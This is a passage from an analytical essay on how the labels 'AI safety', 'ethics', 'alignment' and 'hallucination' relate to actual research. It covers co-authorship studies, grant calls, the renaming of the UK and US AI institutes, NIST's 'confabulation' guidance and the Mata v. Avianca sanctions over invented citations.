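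That description can't be right, because those percentages leave no room for mixed authors. They imply that about 47 of every 100 links join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 cross the divide, which adds up to 100. Excluding mixed authors would not produce these figures either. If someone with only safety papers and someone with only ethics papers wrote a paper together, its label would make at least one of them mixed, so no links could cross the divide. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have assigned mixed authors to one side or the other, by a rule they do not explain. About half of the people in the "two communities" had published work with both kinds of keyword.

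The keywords "interpretability" and "explainability" count towards safety, while "transparency" counts towards ethics, so two papers that explain how a program decides on loans could end up on opposite sides because of their wording. In a check on 225 papers, the keywords matched 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but had false positive rates of 41% and 56% respectively. The language model then removed many irrelevant papers, but the scores of the remaining papers still depended on the keywords.

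To some extent, the study measures whether co-authors share a vocabulary, which they usually do. If two people write three papers about jailbreaks together, those papers link them as co-authors and also give both of them the safety label.

### What the shuffled labels can show

Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with two kinds of randomized network. In one, they kept every link between authors but assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, 1,000 times. In the other, they kept each author's number of links but rewired the links at random. The share of links within a community was significantly higher in the real network than in either comparison.

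This is good evidence that the labels are not scattered randomly among co-authors. It doesn't show that there are two communities, because shuffling the authors' labels also removes the agreement that comes from shared papers. A fairer comparison would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate each author's label. Co-authors would still agree fairly often, and any observed agreement above that level would be better evidence of a divide.

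The shuffled labels are more informative about the claim that a few people connect the two fields. Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics, but the figure in their results is for authors. To calculate it, they looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and counted how many chains passed through the best-connected people.

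| Chains that pass through | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

With random labels, the top 5% still carry 86.4% of the chains. The concentration therefore has very little to do with safety and ethics. A few prolific people connect almost everyone in this network, so they would connect any two randomly chosen groups within it.

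Roytburg and Miller also call the connection fragile, because the share of chains passing through the top 1% falls to zero once they remove the 100 best-connected authors. But 1% of the network is only about 46 people, and the share also falls to zero when the labels are shuffled.

The distances between researchers are just as ambiguous:

| Pairs connected within | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
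|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Roytburg and Miller emphasise that a safety researcher and an ethics researcher have a 16.9% chance of being connected within five steps, below the 21.5% they would expect with random labels. But that is still slightly higher than the chance for two ethics researchers, which is odd if the main barrier lies between the fields. The safety researchers are more densely connected as a group than the ethics researchers.

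The study still gives some reason to believe in a divide, since 83% is well above half and shared papers may not explain all of the difference. But nobody has applied the method to two topics whose researchers are not in dispute, such as translation and summarisation, where the figure might be just as high. Co-authorship also doesn't measure whether people read each other's work. It is therefore still unknown whether sharing the word "alignment" led researchers on social harm and researchers on AI takeover to cite each other more.

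### Sorting papers by where they came from

One way to avoid the keyword problem is to sort papers by source. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) took 1,770 ethics papers from the two main conferences on AI ethics. For safety, which had no comparable conference, they combined the 383 papers from their earlier review with 1,397 others, mostly from laboratories and research groups known for safety work. One of them read all 3,550 titles and abstracts in random order and recorded which risks and remedies each paper discussed.

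Only the ethics papers contained much discussion of the environment, managing workers by algorithm, or how people can challenge automated decisions. Members of the public often took part in the ethics research but almost never in the safety research. Work on outsiders who tamper with an agent's rewards, and on programs that improve themselves, appeared almost entirely in the safety papers.

Ethics and safety researchers also worked on many of the same issues, including interpretability, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use and hallucination, though often for different reasons. Ethics researchers tended to want explanations of a system's decisions so that somebody could answer for its failures, while safety researchers wanted them to prevent the failures.

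The texts have also become more alike over time, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the typical ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that some of this convergence may come from researchers using the same AI tools to write their abstracts. If the trend is real, it counts against the idea that the labels are pushing research apart.

Choosing papers by conference or laboratory introduces a division, since a conference with "ethics" in its name attracts papers on ethics. But the method doesn't depend on whether someone writes "transparency" or "interpretability", so the differences in subject matter are probably real. It doesn't show whether the labels cause them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study money or the social life of the two groups, and they accept that such factors may drive the most hostile disputes.

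They describe four ways of dealing with the tension: attacking the other side, ignoring it, sharing a venue while working separately, and looking for problems to solve together. They favour the last, though they concede that it could hide real conflicts. To isolate the effect of the label, researchers could send reviewers the same abstract on interpretability, call it "AI safety" in half the copies and "AI ethics" in the rest, and compare the scores.

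### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Roytburg and Miller link the divide to a complaint from each side. Some engineers find calls for justice or inclusion too vague to build into a system. Many ethics researchers believe that talk about existential risk takes attention, talent and money away from people AI is already harming. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, made the ethics researchers' complaint and said that "[f]earmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

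Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break down the argument that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms through effects such as more hype and investment. For each effect, they ask whether it has happened, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would be a distraction. They think a simpler explanation for the investment is that ChatGPT attracted it, and that the resulting race to build AI made people more worried about extinction. They take more seriously the possibility that technology executives distract from present harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves. But that depends on what the executives do, and they could resist regulation without mentioning extinction.

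In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions, either about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms or about its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

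Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In every group in the third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

One result does fit the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses (*p* = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a slight rise, well within what chance could produce, so the earlier drop was probably a fluke.

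This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that frightening headlines make the public care less about present harms. It also eases one worry in *AI Safety for Everyone*, that people will come to think of AI safety only in terms of extinction. But participants saw a handful of headlines once and answered immediately, so the experiments can't show the effects of years of such coverage.

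More importantly, people can rate two risks as high at the same time, but a researcher who spends a year on one problem can't spend that year on another. Freire and colleagues similarly note that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. They cite Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI leave documented harms less visible. The distraction argument is more plausible for institutions than for newspaper readers because institutions have fixed budgets and crowded agendas.

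The available figures give little support to the argument that researchers were distracted. Over the six years that Roytburg and Miller studied, the conferences published about as many pure ethics papers as pure safety papers. Distraction is still possible, because there might have been even more ethics papers if nobody had talked about extinction. A better test would follow individual authors to see whether people who began with fairness or privacy moved to catastrophic risk after 2022, and whether newcomers replaced them. Roytburg and Miller's data already contain the names and dates needed for this. Testing the argument on funders would require their budgets, to see whether spending on one kind of research reduced spending on the other.

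## Funding calls, renamed institutes and the work behind them

Funders of research on "AI safety" or "alignment" have to tell applicants which projects qualify. Their calls for proposals therefore contain some of the most practical definitions of these terms, since projects that fall outside the definition don't get funded.

The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's university research, published the funding call *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* in 2023. OpenAI launched *Superalignment Fast Grants* later that year in partnership with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, published *A Call for AI Safety Research* in 2025. In July 2025 a British-led coalition opened the fund described in the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. The original planned spending of the four programmes totalled about $90 million.

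| Programme | Planned amount | What the word covers | Who could apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, 2023 | $20 million over two years | Safety: a system behaves acceptably in rare, unfamiliar or uncertain conditions | US universities and non-profits |
| OpenAI, 2023 | $10 million | Alignment: people can steer and trust AI much smarter than they are | Academic laboratories, non-profits, individual researchers and graduate students |
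| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | About $40 million | Misalignment: AI pursues goals nobody gave it and harms people | Researchers and organisations, including newcomers to the field |
| UK Alignment Project, 2025 | £15 million, later £27 million | Alignment: AI follows our goals, avoids harmful behaviour and stays under human control | Universities, non-profits and companies in any country |

### Where the definitions made a difference

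NSF let applicants define safety for the system they were studying. But they had to explain their definition in plain English, set out the conditions under which the system would be safe, and include a plan for testing the claim. If any part was missing, NSF would return the proposal without reviewing it. Undesirable behaviour, under the call, includes crashes, wrong predictions, unjustified confidence in unfamiliar conditions and "competently achieving unintended objectives". Many researchers would call the last of these misalignment.

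NSF would not fund projects that made a system safer mainly by making it more accurate. Ren and colleagues recommended much the same rule a year later. NSF also would not fund research on protecting systems against adversaries, probably because it has other programmes for computer security.

A project on jailbreaks was therefore ineligible for NSF's safety money in 2023. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million to that programme, a quarter of the planned total. In 2025 it put jailbreaks at the top of its own list of 21 research areas and marked the topic as one of its favourites. Both programmes were for work on "safety", but the word did not specify whether jailbreaks were included, so eligibility depended on each programme's rules.

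In its first round, NSF funded 11 projects for $10.9 million. About half concern robots, vehicles, power grids or other autonomous machinery. A team at the University of Virginia planned to test self-driving software on rare but realistic situations that might make it fail, and one at Princeton wanted to build a supervisor that watches a robot and intervenes when necessary. Only one project summary, from Harvard, mentions ChatGPT. Engineers worked on the safety of machines like these long before chatbots existed, so much of this research would probably have looked familiar to them whatever the program was called.

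One of the 11 summaries also crosses the division between safety and ethics. In it, researchers at UCLA and the University of Illinois promised algorithms that would reduce unexpected failures, prevent discrimination, and "align AI systems with human values and societal norms". A keyword search would classify this project under safety, ethics and alignment, though this overlap may have more to do with how people write grant summaries than with the research.

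OpenAI's call has a narrower subject but uses "alignment" in two ways. OpenAI says developers align today's systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback. It then asks what will replace this method when a system can write a million lines of code that no human can reliably check. The suggested topics included getting a strong model to learn well from weak supervision, examining a model's internal workings, and using AI to help people judge other AI systems' output. Laboratories and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship.

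Open Philanthropy defines misaligned AI systems as those that might "pursue goals that no one gave them and harm people in the process", which is close to the takeover-avoidance ideal that Jha and colleagues describe. A chatbot that invents a court case and a hiring program that copies its designers' prejudices both do harm, but neither would be a natural subject for this call. The chatbot has probably not pursued a goal that no one gave it, and the hiring program has pursued exactly the goal its designers gave it.

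But the definition alone didn't determine the 21 areas. Open Philanthropy says the list is "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and isn't meant as an objective ranking. Such reasons are rarely stated, and this one has more to do with the staff who judged the proposals than with the meaning of "misaligned". The call also discouraged conceptual work on what the risks from powerful AI are, warning that such proposals would face a high bar. Grants could range from $50,000 to $5 million. Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities, reproduces an announcement of two awards under the call to the computer scientist Huan Sun.

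### The British alignment fund

British officials described alignment in several ways when they launched their fund. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* refers to making AI "behave as designed" and to making sure that it "always acts in our interests". Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that systems should do what we want, so that they always act in our best interests. But doing what people want may not serve their interests, as with Gabriel's smoker, who asks for cigarettes and wishes not to want them.

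The confusion probably did little damage, because the call also included two fairly exact questions: how people can stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even when it is trying to, and how they can design systems that don't try to. Christiano's 2018 definition covers only the second question, but the British fund pays for research on both.

The UK AI Security Institute reports in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It invited 101 teams to write full proposals and funded 60 of them. New partners had raised the total funding to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, so the average project could receive about £450,000.

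The institute describes three of the projects:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict than those of current methods.

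Silverstein helped develop this training method before the award. The team will test whether a related change to the model makes training faster and improves performance, and whether the method can steer a model towards better-aligned behaviour. A project like this might be a real change of direction, with researchers applying a useful technique to a new problem, or it might be work they would have done anyway, with a new purpose added to the proposal. McDermott's warning about researchers who rename their projects when funding changes applies to this kind of case, though nothing in the institute's description suggests that these researchers did so.

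Three of the four calls explicitly invited people who had never worked on the subject. OpenAI did not require experience in alignment research, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had seen many researchers switch to safety, and the funders behind the British call hoped to attract experts who might never have considered the topic. If these funders attracted such people, the money changed what some people study.

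Forty-one teams reached the final stage of the British programme but got no grant. They had much the same interests as the winners and had spent weeks improving their proposals with the institute's help, so comparing what the two groups published over the next three years could help show whether the grants changed what researchers worked on. If the unsuccessful teams mostly went ahead with their alignment projects, the grants changed less than they appear to have done. If those teams dropped the subject, the grants probably mattered a lot, but this would show the effect of the money rather than of the word "alignment". To measure the effect of the word, a funder would have to advertise the same grants under two titles.

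The UK AI Security Institute said in early 2026 that applications for another round of The Alignment Project would open that summer. By August the programme was closed to applicants, and the institute called a similar programme "unlikely" in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The programme's name had not changed, so the label's popularity was evidently not enough to guarantee a second round.

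### Money for reducing false statements

None of the four programmes lists hallucination or factuality among its priorities. NSF's rules might have allowed a project to make a chatbot less overconfident about unfamiliar subjects, but not one that only made it better informed. OpenAI does list honesty, and asks whether researchers could build a lie detector for AI. That would help with a model that states something it internally represents as false, but not with one that has learned the wrong date.

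Research that might reduce hallucinations can still get funding under another name, such as alignment. An alignment fund paid for LawZero's project, which includes a component that tracks how trustworthy information from the web is and helps the model tell fact from opinion. If the component works, the model should make fewer false statements.

Another example is Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL), a group that NIST, the US standards agency, announced in May 2026. It works with IARPA, the research funder for the American intelligence agencies, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, vulnerability to attack, and "flawed and inaccurate reasoning". The aim is to let intelligence analysts rely on language models. Much of this would count as research on hallucination in the broad sense that OpenAI used in 2023, although the announcement doesn't use the word.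 BENGAL is a working group to which organisations contribute expertise, so it isn't directly comparable with a call that offers grants.

A search of grant titles for "hallucination" would miss both examples. It would probably also miss a great deal of spending inside companies, which have a commercial reason to make their products more accurate and don't need to apply for grants to do so.

### Britain replaces "safety" with "security"

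Governments put "safety" in the names of the first official AI institutes. According to NIST (2023), the United States announced its institute at the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Later summits had other titles. France held the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit a year later. In Paris the American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The French hosts had chosen their title before this speech, but both fit a growing interest in what countries could gain from AI.

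On 14 February 2025, a few days after the Paris summit, Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". This is hard to reconcile with Kyle's statement in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change".

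Both can be true only if the institute had not been focusing on bias before, which is roughly what the government claims. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, also said its focus had been on security from the start.

The institute's original remit was broader than this suggests. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that in 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised that the institute would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme ones. When Kyle made the announcement, the remit still included the wider effects of AI on society. So the government narrowed the institute's official purpose, even if few of its staff had worked on the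 subjects it removed.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Official remit | Social harms, including bias and misinformation, as well as extreme risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime and other serious risks, with bias explicitly left out |
| Teams | Staff evaluating serious risks from AI models | The same work, plus a criminal misuse team run jointly with the Home Office |
| Risks from AI systems that escape control | Included | Still included |
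| Outside research | Grants on how AI could disrupt systems such as finance and health care | These grants continue, joined by new funds for security and alignment |

In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, the minister explained where work on bias would go instead (Kyle, 2025). The department already had a Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination, and a programme on AI assurance. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of technology on society, told The Independent that it was "unclear if there's still a plan" to deal with such harms outside the renamed institute. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

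These critics have a good case about the remit, but a remit is a poor guide to what an organisation does. Figures for staffing and spending on bias before and after February 2025 would settle the question, but the announcement includes neither, and it doesn't name any project that the institute stopped. The new criminal misuse team is a definite change, and so is Kyle's instruction that the institute take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not they are openly published. But Kyle could have made both changes without renaming the institute.

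The institute's later grants don't suggest that it abandoned the subjects its old name covered. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*, the institute opened a Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after the announcement, offering up to £200,000 per project for questions in "AI safety and security". It also continued to support 20 projects on risks to society's critical systems, under a programme first announced at the Seoul summit in 2024. The £15 million alignment fund followed in July. Kyle then described alignment as central to the institute's work "since day one", much as he had described security in February.

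The institute's partners include Canada and Australia, which each have an AI Safety Institute and contribute to the Alignment Project. Government bodies with "Safety" and "Security" in their names are therefore supporting the same research, which suggests that an institute's name does not strongly determine what it can fund.

In a statement for the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf (2025) raises a different worry about the new name: "under the banner of security", officials might check the most advanced models only superficially and then declare them ready for military use. Khlaaf welcomes the possibility that the renamed institute will investigate security flaws in these models, but wants evaluators to be independent of partnerships with industry.

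The announcement gives some grounds for this concern, since it also introduced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Anthropic later helped fund the Alignment Project while the institute was evaluating Anthropic's models. Such a relationship could make an evaluator too lenient, whether or not its name includes "Safety", so the remedy is to separate the roles of evaluator and partner rather than restore the old name.

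The British renaming mostly reflected priorities that the government had already chosen. The most likely exception is bias, because the government plainly told staff and applicants in its announcement that bias was no longer a focus. But that statement would have had the same effect if the institute had kept its name.

### The United States drops "safety" from the name

The American institute was at risk of losing staff several months before it was renamed. In February 2025 news organisations reported that the government was about to make large cuts at NIST, which housed the institute. Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, warned that the savings would be trivial and the harm to national security "immense" (Fortune, 2025). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Axios (2025) that losing technical staff would undermine America's ability to "lead in AI".

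Some defenders of the safety institute argued for it in terms of security, innovation and competition with China, presumably because they expected those arguments to work better with a Republican administration. When the administration renamed the institute, it chose words that some of these defenders were already using.

The final name also seems to have come late. On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the new name would still include "Safety". An early draft of the press release gave the organisation largely the same responsibilities as before. On 3 June, the Commerce Department announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

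This is close to the comparison needed to test a name's effect, because officials considered a name with "safety" and one without it within days of each other. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged that the organisation's main role was "more or less the same" under the final name, as it was in the draft that kept "safety". The comparison is imperfect because the reported draft was early, and its exact list of duties might have differed from the final one. But it gives no sign that the organisation lost any of its main functions when "safety" was removed from its name.

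The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) makes the change sound much larger. Lutnick complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and promised that these would no longer limit innovators. The statement then lists less dramatic duties for CAISI, which would make voluntary agreements with developers, test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and help write security guidelines.

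Some of CAISI's duties reflect new priorities. It was to assess foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses and "malign foreign influence", follow the international competition in AI, and resist what the department called burdensome regulation by other governments. The department also told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". Under President Biden, the institute's work had included studying whether future models might become deceptive. An official who took "demonstrable" literally could decide that this risk was too speculative to study, so that word might affect the institute's work more than its new name.

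Several critics saw the new name as important. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, argues that "language is never neutral" and that the change marks a move from reducing long-term risks to pursuing innovation, speed and competitiveness. An essay in Tech Policy Press concludes that CAISI seems less interested in cooperating with other countries than in making them follow America's lead, though it adds that the old institute had also served American dominance. Both may be right about the administration's intentions, but a name that marks a change of priorities is a result of that change rather than its cause. Carvao does not identify a decision that would have gone differently if Lutnick had kept the word "safety".

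CAISI's later work only partly fits the critics' account. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* records that the old institute had arranged to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI renegotiated both agreements and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The agreements allow the government to evaluate models before their public release. CAISI had also published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and asked for advice on the security of AI agents.

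The institute tested more companies' models than before, although Axios had earlier reported that people expected it to turn from safety towards speeding up AI. The White House changed its mind about testing but kept the institute's new name, which contains "innovation" and not "safety". Axios attributes the new agreements to officials' concern about how increasingly powerful models might affect national security.

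The number of agreements is a crude measure, because each could involve a few days' testing or many months'. Spending and staff numbers would be better measures. Before the renaming, Axios pointed out that the resources the administration gave NIST would reveal more about the administration's priorities than the name would. Axios also reports that a new director, Collin Burns, left after four days, reportedly under pressure, which suggests some instability in the organization behind the agreements.

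### The words that NIST removed

NIST also runs a consortium of outside organisations that help it develop ways to measure AI. WIRED reported in March 2025 that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. The story, also published by EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, adds that the revised agreement asked members to prioritise reducing "ideological bias", and that NIST had removed references to tracing the origin of online content and labelling AI-made material.

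NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) invited organisations with expertise in 17 areas. The list NIST published on its website in October 2026 has 11.

| Area in 2023 | October 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI safety, responsible AI, AI fairness, trustworthy AI | Removed |
| Red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), human–AI teaming, socio-technical methods | Removed |
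| AI measurement, governance, system design, deployment and explainability | Kept, with "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" |
| Data documentation, testing methods, workforce skills, psychometrics and economic analysis | Kept |
| No separate entry | "Super Intelligence security vulnerabilities" added |

NIST made the reported changes to the agreement about three months before the institute was renamed and more than a year before the consortium dropped "Safety" from its name, so the decision about priorities came first. Stella Biderman, who directs the non-profit research group Eleuther, told WIRED that the changes came "pretty much" straight from the White House, and that rewriting the plan was necessary for the institute "to continue to exist". If Biderman is right, NIST changed its language because its funding and staff were under threat, and McDermott's prediction about researchers would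 also apply to a government agency.

WIRED could not establish whether the wording would have much effect on the research. An anonymous researcher who worked with the institute predicted it would lead to AI that is "unfair, discriminatory, unsafe". In *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, Whitford (2025) asked how Republican priorities might affect the way NIST studies and evaluates AI.

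The word "bias" shows how difficult it is to infer a research programme's content from its vocabulary. The British government said that its institute would not focus on bias, by which it mainly meant discrimination. The American administration wanted less bias, by which it meant political slant. In 2026 NIST named a group "Bias Effects", but the group's description mentions neither discrimination nor politics. A search for "bias" would find all three documents, which seem to cover the same subject but use the word differently.

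NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* says that much of the earlier work will continue under the consortium's new name, with more emphasis on innovation, investment, security and economic benefit. NIST also restarted the group on chemical and biological security. The FAQs suggest an interruption, since NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" only in August 2026. Any months lost may have mattered more to the research than the words missing from the agreement.

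The amended agreement directly restricts how members describe the consortium in public. They may use only a paragraph supplied by NIST, which contains the phrase "innovative and secure" to describe the development and use of AI. The 2023 notice had used "safe and trustworthy". Members must also send NIST any opinion article for approval before they publish it. A university could run the same tests as before but could not announce that it had joined a consortium on AI safety.

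None of this is evidence that the government cut research grants by searching for forbidden words. The consortium's members contribute expertise, data and facilities, so removing "AI fairness" from the list did not cancel anybody's grant. WIRED did report that some departments, including the Department of Education, had deleted documents that mention diversity, equity and inclusion. To show that officials treated grants the same way, someone would need to compare cancelled grants with similar ones that described the work differently. If projects whose summaries contained certain words lost their money and comparable projects did not, the words would have had a clear effect. This would be a more convincing test than either renaming, because the name, the people in charge and their priorities all changed at about the same time.

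### An order to write "super intelligence"

Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?* that on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal departments to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "superintelligence" and "SI". The order was called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes Trump's explanation that the technology is "not artificial, it's super" and notes that some agencies still write "AI".

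Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, and NIST has not begun to measure one. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page that the agency created nine years before the order and modified the day after it, describes research, testing, guidelines and standards, all of which are ordinary work for NIST. On the consortium's list, "AI Metrology" has become "Super Intelligence Metrology", although the page still calls the group the NIST AI Consortium.

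The order is a useful test because at first it changed the word and very little else. Dickey points out that existing legal definitions remain the same for now. A count of how often federal documents mention superintelligence would show an enormous increase in October 2026, nearly all of it from the new label. In the formula for keyword counts, the order raised *u*, the share of work that uses a particular name, while the amount of work stayed roughly the same.

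The order is only two months old, too recent to have affected many budgets, but it could still influence research. An official might approve a project because "super intelligence" sounds important, or reject one because its author wrote "AI" and seemed disloyal. Giella quotes Trump as calling people who don't use the new term "the enemy", which makes the second possibility slightly less far-fetched. Researchers who study superintelligence in the usual sense, the subject of OpenAI's grants in 2023, may also have to explain when they apply for federal money that they mean machines smarter than people, rather than ordinary AI such as mail-sorting software.

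## Hallucination in official guidance, courts and complaints

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including "confabulation". NIST defines this as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users, and describes "hallucinations" and "fabrications" as colloquial names for the same thing. Companies are not legally required to follow the profile, which NIST wrote for voluntary use.

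NIST defines "confabulation" about as broadly as anyone has defined "hallucination", although critics had recommended the word as more exact. NIST's fuller description also includes output that departs from the prompt or other input, and output that contradicts something the model wrote earlier in the same context. The term therefore covers failures of factuality, faithfulness and consistency. A model that repeats a wrong date from its training data is confabulating by NIST's definition, but not by those of de Boer and colleagues or Farquhar and colleagues.

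NIST comes close to explaining why it avoids "hallucination" in a footnote, where it reports that some commenters objected to that word and "fabrication" because both anthropomorphize AI. NIST regards anthropomorphism as a risk in itself, and elsewhere in the profile it advises organisations to record any human images or mentions of human feelings in their products' interfaces. It doesn't explain why the same objection, which Brender had raised the year before, doesn't apply to "confabulation".

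NIST's account of the cause may matter more than its choice of the word "confabulation". It calls confabulations "a natural result of the way generative models are designed". An organisation that accepts this has to treat false output as a permanent feature of the product and plan for it. NIST is not quite consistent, since in another footnote it suggests that organisations could group confabulation with risks "from malfunction".

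### What NIST wants organisations to do

NIST attaches 18 suggested actions to confabulation. Many would make sense for almost any software, such as setting a minimum standard of performance before approving a release, testing the system in realistic conditions, keeping records of errors and near misses, and retraining or retiring a model that falls outside the limits. A more specific one is to "review and verify sources and citations" in a system's output, both before release and afterwards. None of the 18 calls for developers to make a model abstain when it lacks the information to answer.

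NIST labels each action in the profile with the risks it addresses, so a manager worried about one risk can find the relevant actions. But the two that deal most directly with false statements, comparing output with known facts and using fact-checking techniques, are labelled "information integrity" and not "confabulation". A manager who looked only for confabulation would miss them. The way NIST sorted the actions could therefore affect what somebody does at work, and the effect would have been the same if NIST had called the category "hallucination".

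### Whether the public changed the wording

NIST posted a draft on 29 April 2024 and took comments until 2 June. NIST lists about 80 submissions, including ones from OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. KPMG's *NIST Draft AI Guidance, Report, and Global Plan* (2024), a summary published while comments were still open, already lists the risk as "Confabulation (e.g., 'hallucinations' or 'fabrications')". The comments therefore can't have led NIST to choose the term.

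NIST kept this name even though it renamed other risks between the draft and the final version. KPMG's summary of the draft lists "dangerous or violent recommendations" and "toxicity, bias, and homogenization", which became "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content" and "Harmful Bias or Homogenization" in the final profile. The public comments may have prompted the footnote about anthropomorphism, although NIST also consulted a large working group and could have had its members in mind.

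The doctors who argued for "confabulation" in 2023 could have influenced NIST's choice of the term, since they made their case first, but NIST doesn't credit them. Much of the research NIST relies on uses "hallucination", which it considers colloquial, so readers who want to know more about confabulation soon have to search for that term instead. NIST's section on confabulation links to the survey of hallucination by Ji and colleagues. It also describes "legal confabulations" as pervasive and links to a study whose title calls them legal hallucinations.

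There is little sign that "confabulation" replaced "hallucination" elsewhere in government. When NIST announced its BENGAL group in 2026, it wrote of "flawed and inaccurate reasoning". State attorneys general, as described below, chose "delusional". Showing that the profile influenced other agencies' vocabulary would require finding guidance that uses "confabulation" and cites NIST for it.

### Invented cases in court

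The best-known court ruling on AI-generated citations came a year before the profile. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over an injury on a flight, and his lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (Castel, 2023), a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm, each liable for the full amount. They also had to send a letter, with the fake opinion enclosed, to each judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as an opinion's author.

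In the *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper" about getting help from a reliable AI tool, and mentioned it alongside help from junior lawyers, law students and legal databases. But Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure gives lawyers what Castel called a "gatekeeping role" in making sure their filings are accurate. On this view, a lawyer who signed a filing that cited an invented case would have failed in that duty even if a student, rather than an AI tool, had made it up.

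The lawyers were penalized mainly for what they did after ChatGPT produced the false citations. *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases* (Ambrogi, 2023) reports Castel's view that their conduct might not have warranted sanctions if they had admitted the truth soon after the other side questioned the cases, or after the court ordered them to produce copies. Instead they "doubled down". Castel found bad faith because of "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court". Conscious avoidance means suspecting that something is wrong and deliberately not finding out.

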